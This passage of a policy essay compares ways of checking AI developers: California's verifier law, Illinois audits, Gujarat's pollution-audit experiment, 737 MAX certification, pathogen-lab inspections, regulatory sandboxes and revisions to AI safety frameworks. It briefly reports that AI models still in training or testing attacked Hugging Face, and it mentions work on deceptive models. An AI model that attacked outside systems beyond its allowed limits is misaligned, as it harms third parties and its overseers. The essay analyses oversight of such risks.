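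GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the bill's final text. An applicant to become a verifier would have to prove its expertise and propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use. Once approved, it would assess the risks of an AI system and could audit the internal controls a developer needs to comply with state law. For example, it might check whether a company runs the tests it promised in its published safety framework.

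The law sets no safety outcomes, although these were central to Hadfield and Clark's model. The agency will judge whether a verifier is competent and independent, and the verifier will largely decide what to measure. The law also does not require any developer to hire a verifier.

A developer that does hire a verifier gains little protection. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the original shield, argued that a company could already tell a court that it had followed good standards. The final clause probably adds little to what a company could already argue.

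Removing the shield was still a clear improvement. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people", and the first version of SB 813 might well have done so. But the change gives companies less reason to pay for verification. The law may mainly attract developers that expect to pass or whose customers insist on a certificate. A more valuable certificate would attract more developers but also give them a stronger reason to look for a lenient verifier.

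### A compulsory audit in Illinois

California also enacted AB 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Only auditors on the registry may offer or conduct AI audits in the state, as the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains.

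Illinois has gone further with SB 315, also enacted in 2026, which requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year and sets rules for the auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results. Virginia's HB 797 so far only directs a legislative commission to study licensing verifiers and recommend a bill, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

The Chicago Tribune column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers* (2026) says the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist". A few organisations do similar work, but it is expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face with computing credits from OpenAI, the company under investigation. A small verifier could hardly afford many such investigations without the developers' money.

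SB 813 allows a developer to pay its verifier a reasonable market rate, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The verifier must also manage its conflicts of interest and stay free of the developer's control. The Transparency Coalition expects reputation to help keep verifiers honest too, as in financial accounting, where Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But even a verifier that never takes a bribe has an incentive to be lenient, because a dissatisfied developer can hire a different one the next year.

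### 473 factories in Gujarat

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat offer a test of this problem. From 1996, a court order required factories likely to pollute heavily to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution control board. The board recertified auditors every two years and could ban them for inaccurate reports, and an audit firm could not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row. But auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), well below the usual cost of taking the measurements.

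Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different arrangement together with the board. Of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, they left 240 under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, nearly twice what plants under the old system said they paid.
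- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. The auditors had reported readings in a narrow band just below the limit for 73% of the plants, which would attract little attention. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

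False reports of this kind were 80% less common under the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants it had not chosen and could not bargain with. So the improvement did not come only from recruiting more honest firms. Under the new system, too many readings still fell just below the limit.

The plants responded by polluting less. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, reports a 28% fall in emissions. In Duflo and colleagues' paper, average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of a fall in water pollution. The fall in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also contributed to the difference, and when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank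 to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Most of the reduction came from plants far above the limits, which faced the board's harshest penalties. In the year before the study, the board had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants, so a bad report could have serious consequences. Honest auditors would probably have achieved much less if the board had ignored their reports.

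The experiment tested the changes as a package, so its results don't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A well-paid auditor might still take a bribe if nobody repeats the measurements, and a factory that chooses its auditor will keep looking for a lenient one.

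In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment and fixed fees to the whole state. Factories now pay for the audits again, but software chooses the auditor. The board also approved repeat measurements by academics, but by 2019 the only check was still its own officials reading the reports. The funder 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the delay. The statewide system is weaker than the one in the experiment, so the 80% figure may not apply to it.

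### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

American aircraft certification went wrong even though a powerful regulator, the FAA, had the final say. The FAA delegates part of the work to manufacturers; for example, it authorises some Boeing employees to confirm on its behalf that the company's designs meet federal requirements.

The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically, contributed to both crashes.

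In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. FAA engineers struggled to do their own certification work while overseeing Boeing's, and the arrangement did not make Boeing's authorised staff independent enough. One of those staff raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them to the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler.

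The government was partly to blame. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Public funding therefore does not guarantee a checker's independence either.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification of the 737 MAX had complied with the rules. Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee spent 18 months investigating the aircraft's two fatal crashes. They replied in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that two such crashes of a compliant aircraft proved that the regulatory system itself was flawed.

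SB 813 would not allow Boeing's arrangement, because a verifier may not depend on the developer for its operations or management. But even with independent verifiers, California could end up as poorly informed as the FAA was. SB 813 requires verifiers to send the agency and the legislature yearly summaries of their methods, but not each assessment, so the agency could easily approve verifiers for years without learning how to judge their work.

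The inspector general also found that the FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in an existing aircraft model. AI companies change their models far more often than Boeing changes its aircraft. The first version of SB 813 required certifiers to define which updates would need a new certificate, but the final law does not.

### Federal inspectors for dangerous pathogens

A government can also do the checking itself. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory registers with the CDC or the Agriculture Department's inspection service. The FBI runs background checks, and inspectors visit before the laboratory receives approval. The laboratory needs plans to prevent theft and infection and to respond to emergencies. It must renew its registration every three years, and inspectors can visit unannounced between renewals.

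In *Catching bugs*, a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) found no sign that the programme delegates inspections to private bodies. By 2016, when about 300 organisations were registered, the programme had suspended or revoked the registration of about ten. By late 2021 it had prevented about ten potentially hazardous experiments.

These figures are good evidence that the programme uses its power to stop work, but weaker evidence that it prevents accidents, because nobody knows what those laboratories would otherwise have done. Anderson-Samways and Acharya also relied partly on interviews with three former CDC officials who had worked with the programme and may have been inclined to favour it.

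They concluded that AI regulators could follow the programme in licensing dangerous work at the research stage while leaving low-risk work alone. SB 813 is weaker here, because its minimum criteria for verifiers refer to AI systems "in operation", which may not cover models that a company is still training or testing, like those that attacked Hugging Face.

The programme's main weakness is its fixed list, which can miss a newly engineered pathogen, as the older American policies on risky research did. Canada combines a list with a duty to assess the risks of other potentially dangerous work. Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommend the same combination for AI. They add that where nobody can assess a risk reliably, governments may need to slow or pause development until someone can.

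They think the programme shows that federal inspectors can oversee a highly technical field if they receive continuous training and outside advice. But governments have found it much harder to hire AI specialists. This is the best practical argument for private verifiers, which can offer higher salaries. It also suggests a division of labour in which private verifiers carry out all the assessments and the state repeats a sample, which requires far fewer experts.

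### Gujarat's safeguards in California's law

SB 813 has more in common with Gujarat's old system than with the one that worked:

| | Gujarat's old system | The experiment | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The factory | A lottery | The developer |
| Who pays? | The factory, at a price it negotiates | A central pool, at a flat rate | The developer, at a market rate that cannot depend on the result |
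| Does anyone repeat the measurements? | Rarely | Yes, 20% of them | The law does not require it |
| Is there a reward for accuracy? | No | Yes, in the second year | No |
| What can happen to a bad auditor? | Loss of certification | Loss of certification | Loss of approval |

The ban on payment by results improves on Gujarat's old system, in which a factory and its auditor could agree in advance what the report would contain. However, SB 813 lacks even that system's three-year limit on working with the same client. Illinois has made the audit compulsory, which the Gujarat experiment also relied on, but neither a mandate nor a ban on payment by results prevents a company from choosing a lenient auditor.

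A lottery would be harder to run for AI than for textile factories. It requires several verifiers that can all do the same job, and a developer would have to give its secrets to an organisation it had not chosen. A state could let developers object to a verifier with a specific conflict of interest, such as work for a competitor, and then draw again. Illinois would be a better place to try this than California, where a developer that disliked its assigned verifier could decline to be verified.

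California could add repeat checks more easily. When it writes its criteria, the agency could require verifiers to let another team repeat some of their tests as a condition of approval. In Gujarat, each reading had a 20% chance of a repeat check, so an auditor who falsified ten readings had about an 89% chance that the colleges would repeat at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). At the same rate, a verifier that wrote one misleading report on a dangerous model would face only a 20% chance of a repeat check. But there are only a few frontier developers, so a state could afford to repeat part of every assessment.

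Repeat checks would catch a verifier that invented or softened its results, but not a test that measures the wrong thing, because the second team would get the same reassuring answer. The colleges in Gujarat could measure the pollution itself, while AI evaluators have no equally direct measurement.

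## Rules designed to be revised

California has to write criteria for its AI verifiers before anyone knows how to measure what the verifiers are supposed to detect, so some of the criteria will probably be wrong. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) describes a way to prepare for such mistakes. Under planned adaptation, a strict form of adaptive oversight, the rule-maker commits in advance to reconsidering a rule from scratch and arranges for someone to gather new evidence for the review. The rule-maker then has to decide whether to keep, tighten or loosen the rule.

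Before this approach had a name, American presidents from Carter to Clinton told agencies to review their existing rules. Only the first President Bush's 90-day review in 1992 left a public record of what the agencies did, and a senior adviser from his party later found it hard to identify specific changes that resulted.

### Five programmes out of 32

McCray and colleagues started with the record of the 1992 review and asked administrative lawyers and officials for further examples. They collected 32 federal initiatives, mostly in environment, health and safety, and checked whether each one had happened and had changed more than paperwork. More than half failed this check. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the team could not confirm that any agency had kept them.

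Some of the others changed rules without gathering evidence, while others gathered evidence but left their rules as they were. The federal highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used a study to adjust a rule.

Five of the 32 programmes qualified: air-quality standards, aircraft safety, the monitoring of drugs after approval, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. The team had looked for programmes with a reputation for revising their rules, so planned adaptation was probably rarer in American regulation as a whole than in this sample.

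Rules can also be revised in response to accidents instead of on a schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps investigators ready to examine every civil aviation crash and sends the regulator recommended changes. A 1975 law made the board independent of the Department of Transportation, after cargo doors had failed in flight on some DC-10s and critics had accused the FAA, among others, of resisting its advice. The board cannot order anyone to act, but the authorities have adopted over 80% of its more than 10,000 recommendations.

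In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide whether to change the rule. McCray and colleagues also found that Congress or another outsider had usually pushed the agencies into this.

### The five-year review of air quality

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for six common air pollutants. In 1977, as a last-minute detail of a larger bill, Congress required the agency to review the science behind each limit every five years.

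EPA's research staff first summarise what scientists know about a pollutant's effects on health. A committee of outside specialists then checks that the summary is sound and up to date. Policy officials wait for this check before considering whether to recommend a different limit to the head of the agency, who decides.

The reviews changed how the agency regulates particulate matter, the tiny particles in smoke and exhaust. The first limit covered all airborne particles because officials were worried about visible black smoke. Later studies linked the smaller particles most strongly to disease, so EPA moved the limit to particles under 10 micrometres across and then added one for those under 2.5. Congress paid for much of the research through a ten-year programme meant to inform the coming reviews. This supports one of the better arguments for planned adaptation, which is that people have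 little reason to fund research into whether a decision was right if they regard it as permanent.

Limits on particulates may have produced about two-thirds of the measured benefits of federal regulation. The White House budget office attributed about three-quarters of those benefits to clean air rules, and one analyst attributed 90% of the clean air benefits to controlling particulates (0.75 × 0.9 ≈ 0.68). Both estimates are very uncertain.

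EPA has often missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to proceed. McCray and colleagues suggest that a longer cycle might be good enough, given how slowly the science moves. But opponents could sue because Congress had put the deadline in a statute. They would have had little to sue over if the agency had merely announced plans to review its limits.

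A deadline also does not guarantee that the decision follows the evidence. In 2018 EPA disbanded a panel of specialists advising on particulates, and in 2020 it left the limits unchanged. In 2024, under a different president, it cut the main annual limit from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre.

Agencies have good reasons to dislike reopening their rules. Rules that may soon disappear are hard to enforce, changing them can make an agency look weak, and reviewing them takes staff time away from writing new ones. McCray and colleagues speculate that companies prefer a poor rule to a changing one, and that campaign groups fear companies will outspend them at each review. iGEM avoids most of these problems because its teams start new projects every year, whereas a factory owner who has just installed filters cannot start again so easily.

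The July 2026 US policy on high-risk biology requires regular reviews, but no independent body is responsible for collecting evidence for them. The national centre for accident data proposed in NIH's draft biosafety policy could supply some of that evidence.

### Britain's financial sandbox

A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement that lets a firm try out a product under supervision while the product is still easy to change. This produces evidence earlier, which is one response to the Collingridge dilemma. The term here does not refer to the isolated computer environments in which AI companies test their agents.

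Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016. Suppose a start-up has a new way of sending money abroad but cannot tell how existing rules apply to it. The firm asks to join the sandbox and has to show that the product is new, could benefit consumers and is ready to test. The firm and the regulator agree on how many customers can take part, how long the test will run (typically about six months) and how the firm will compensate anyone who loses money. The regulator can grant a restricted licence, waive one of its own rules or explain in writing how it will interpret one, but it cannot waive an act of Parliament. At the end, the firm reports its results and decides whether to seek a full licence.

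Firms seem to benefit from regulatory sandboxes. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) cites a major study in which firms raised significantly more capital after entering a sandbox than comparable firms outside. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements estimated the increase at about 15% over two years. Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) reports that firms that completed testing received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, and that authorisation took 40% less time than usual. The investment figure is a poor measure of the sandbox's effect, because the regulator chose promising firms and the figure excludes those that did not finish. The comparison with similar firms is more credible.

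These figures measure how well the sandbox served the firms in it, not whether customers were safer or whether the regulator wrote better rules afterwards. Critics cited by The Regulatory Review think the model makes products look officially approved without addressing risks to the financial system as a whole.

### The sandboxes required by the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up an AI sandbox or take part in one. In a sandbox, a developer and the national authority agree on a plan for the aims, timetable, methods and safeguards of a test. The developer can later use records from the sandbox to help show that its system complies with the act.

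The legal relief is narrower than in Britain. A developer that follows the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines, and it may use personal data in certain public-interest projects under strict conditions. It still has to compensate anyone it harms. If a company tested software that ranks job applicants and the authority's advice was wrong, the company would escape a fine, but an applicant harmed by the software could still claim compensation. Critics think this liability may keep developers away. Removing it would leave applicants uncompensated for harm from an experiment they may not have chosen to join.

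National authorities must report incidents and lessons to the European AI Office each year, and these reports may inform later changes to the law. Spain has gone furthest. According to *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), its sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems, and the Spanish authority drew on the experience in guidelines it published that December. The guidelines help companies apply the existing rules, so they are evidence that the authority learned from the sandbox, but not yet that those lessons have changed the law.

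In August 2025, only Spain had a working sandbox, five states were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not announced a plan, according to Deirdre Ahern's *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025). Ahern attributes the difficulty to problems with capacity, coordination and attracting developers. The Regulatory Review still counted only one sandbox in operation in May 2026. The count depends on what qualifies as operational, and the Future of Life Institute had already listed Denmark's sandbox as operational a year earlier. Germany began with a simulated sandbox, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes*.

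The original deadline was 2 August 2026. On 29 June the Council gave final approval to an amendment that moved it to 2 August 2027 (Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The amendment also allows the AI Office to run an EU-wide sandbox, with priority for smaller companies (CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*).

Marcelin warns that if national sandboxes differ in strictness, developers may choose a lenient one, much as factories in Gujarat chose lenient auditors. Member states have begun to address this. On 4 December 2026 the Council announced non-binding common principles for sandboxes of all kinds, including procedures for stopping harmful tests and guidance on evaluating results (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, reads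 the Commission's original proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up, and many governments do want sandboxes mainly to help innovators.

### A coordinator without powers

Sandboxes depend on one regulator being in charge of a product, but many new technologies have no single regulator. In *Coordinating Technology Governance* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015), the law professor Gary Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach proposed a "governance coordination committee" for each major emerging technology, to help coordinate the work of agencies, companies, standards bodies and campaign groups.

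Their main example is nanotechnology, which by their count had more than a dozen significant "soft law" schemes, meaning codes, standards and voluntary programmes that nobody can enforce in court. Several federal agencies, university centres and think tanks were working separately on the same questions. A company that wanted to handle nanomaterials responsibly could choose among many sets of advice and still not know whether any of them would satisfy a regulator.

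A committee would list the existing schemes, point out gaps and contradictions, and bring the parties together to discuss them. It would collect research in one place and give journalists and the public a source they could trust. It would not regulate anyone, but when it found a dangerous gap, it would look first for a voluntary solution and recommend legislation only if that failed. For drones, for example, it might notice that the aviation regulator was not dealing with privacy, and work with industry and legislators to decide who should deal with it and who should pay.

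The closest precedent was the International Council on Nanotechnology, which ran meetings, a database of safety studies and an online guide to good practice. Its main income was a $50,000 annual membership fee from companies, which made some campaign groups reluctant to take part. The council has since closed.

That history largely explains why nobody has built a committee on the scale Marchant and Wallach proposed. Coordination benefits everyone a little, so no single company or agency has a strong reason to pay for it, and industry funding makes a coordinator less neutral and therefore less useful. Marchant and Wallach suggested legislation, a foundation, or a mix of public and private funding, but did not choose among them. The Health Effects Institute uses such a mix, with funding from EPA and the car industry.

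Giving the committee authority is just as difficult. Marchant and Wallach acknowledged that it would need credibility to gain influence and influence to gain credibility, and they hoped that respected retired leaders might take up the cause. They also imagined the committee telling an industry to regulate itself or face stricter laws. A company would take this threat seriously only if it thought legislators were ready to act, but Marchant and Wallach wanted the committee because legislation is slow.

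They recommended artificial intelligence as a good field for a pilot because positions on it were not yet fixed in 2015. The UN's scientific panel on AI now does some of the information-gathering they had in mind, but it does not reconcile the differing California, New York and European rules on reporting incidents.

### What the AI companies have changed

Frontier AI companies revise their safety rules far more often than governments revise theirs. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each document lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes how the company will test for them and what safeguards it will require if a model has them. Anthropic modelled its safety levels on the biosafety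 levels used in laboratories, and promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

These are some of the most important changes up to February 2026:

| Date | Company | Change | Effect | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Longest interval between full rounds of tests rises from three months to six | Looser | To avoid rushed, poorer tests |
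| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Recommended security levels for dangerous abilities, and a first approach to deceptive models | Tighter | Experience with the first version, and outside advice |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | New threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes | Tighter | To clarify when stronger safeguards are needed |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion is no longer a tracked risk | Looser | Usage rules and investigations of misuse deal with it better |
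| April 2025 | OpenAI | Safeguards may be reduced if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | Looser | The overall level of risk would already have changed |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Harmful manipulation added, and safety reviews extended to some large internal uses | Tighter | New research on manipulation, and the risks of internal use |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | No more promise to pause alone, but regular risk reports and outside review of some of them | Looser on stopping, tighter on disclosure | Competitors would carry on, and one company cannot achieve some safeguards by itself |

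In May 2025, about a week before first releasing a model under its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Employees with access to the systems that handle a model's weights are among the people best placed to steal them. The narrower standard may have realistically reflected what the company could defend against, but Anthropic made the change just before it would have had to meet the original requirement.

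The companies have tightened their rules mostly by adding risks to watch for and documents to write. Several of the changes that loosened the rules affect when a company would have to stop or wait, and those requirements are the expensive ones to follow. Within five months of each other, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks and Google DeepMind added manipulation, which is nearly the same subject. Both companies may manage the danger adequately, but neither had to convince anyone outside the company that its decision was sound.

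The reasons differ in quality. Anthropic argues that testing less often gives more reliable results, and an outside expert could check this by comparing rushed tests with slower ones. OpenAI's clause about competitors depends on what other companies do. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met these conditions.

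Competition is still a serious reason. If a rival has already released a model that can help build a weapon, one company's restraint protects fewer people. Anthropic's February 2026 change is also consistent with its chief executive's call in September for the whole industry to slow down, since he was asking for a collective commitment rather than a unilateral one. But every company can make the same argument about the others, and the least careful company then sets the standard.

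California's SB 53 now requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, but a company that revises the framework first only has to publish a justification, and nobody is responsible for judging whether that justification is adequate. METR reviews the risk reports that Anthropic writes under its policy, but does not approve revisions to the policy.

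### Drift and obsolescence

Critics of flexible rules fear that the rules will drift towards what suits the people they regulate. Companies follow every revision closely and can pay experts to argue for the changes they want, while the public rarely notices revisions. The May 2025 security change and the clause about competitors are the kind of revisions these critics would expect.

Governments can also drift from the rules they set. The amendment that delayed Europe's sandboxes also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, before those rules had applied. One reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standards only in October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). This was a practical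 reason for delay, but it gave no evidence about whether the rules would protect anyone. The amendment also tightened other parts of the act. It banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and cut the extra time companies had to label AI-generated content from six months to three.

Frequent changes also disadvantage careful companies. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) argues that the experimentation built into the AI Act makes its rules less stable. A company that spent money to comply by August 2026 gained little over a competitor that waited for the postponement, so both may be less willing to prepare early for the next deadline.

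But fixed rules become outdated, sometimes dangerously. If EPA had kept its original limit, it would still be focusing on visible smoke while finer particles did most of the harm. The American list of 15 dangerous agents did not cover risky work on other agents. AI changes faster than either air pollution or virology, and a company still required to use its 2023 tests would be checking for the wrong things.

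This is a convincing case for revising rules, but not for letting the regulated party decide when and how. Loosening a rule is not necessarily a sign of drift. EPA's reviews relaxed some limits and tightened others, and iGEM narrowed its gene drive rule after six false alarms. Both made these changes for reasons related to the danger, and at EPA, outside scientists checked the evidence before officials decided. The companies' revisions have no equivalent outside check.

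An air-quality review takes years, which would be too slow for AI, but separating the roles doesn't require that much time. A company could tighten its framework immediately but give notice before loosening it. During the notice period, the old rule would stay in force and an outside evaluator would publish an opinion on the company's reasons. A mistaken restriction would then last a few weeks longer than necessary, a minor drawback unless the restriction was itself causing harm. California could start by amending SB 53 to make companies publish their justification 30 days before loosening a framework, instead of up to 30 days afterwards.
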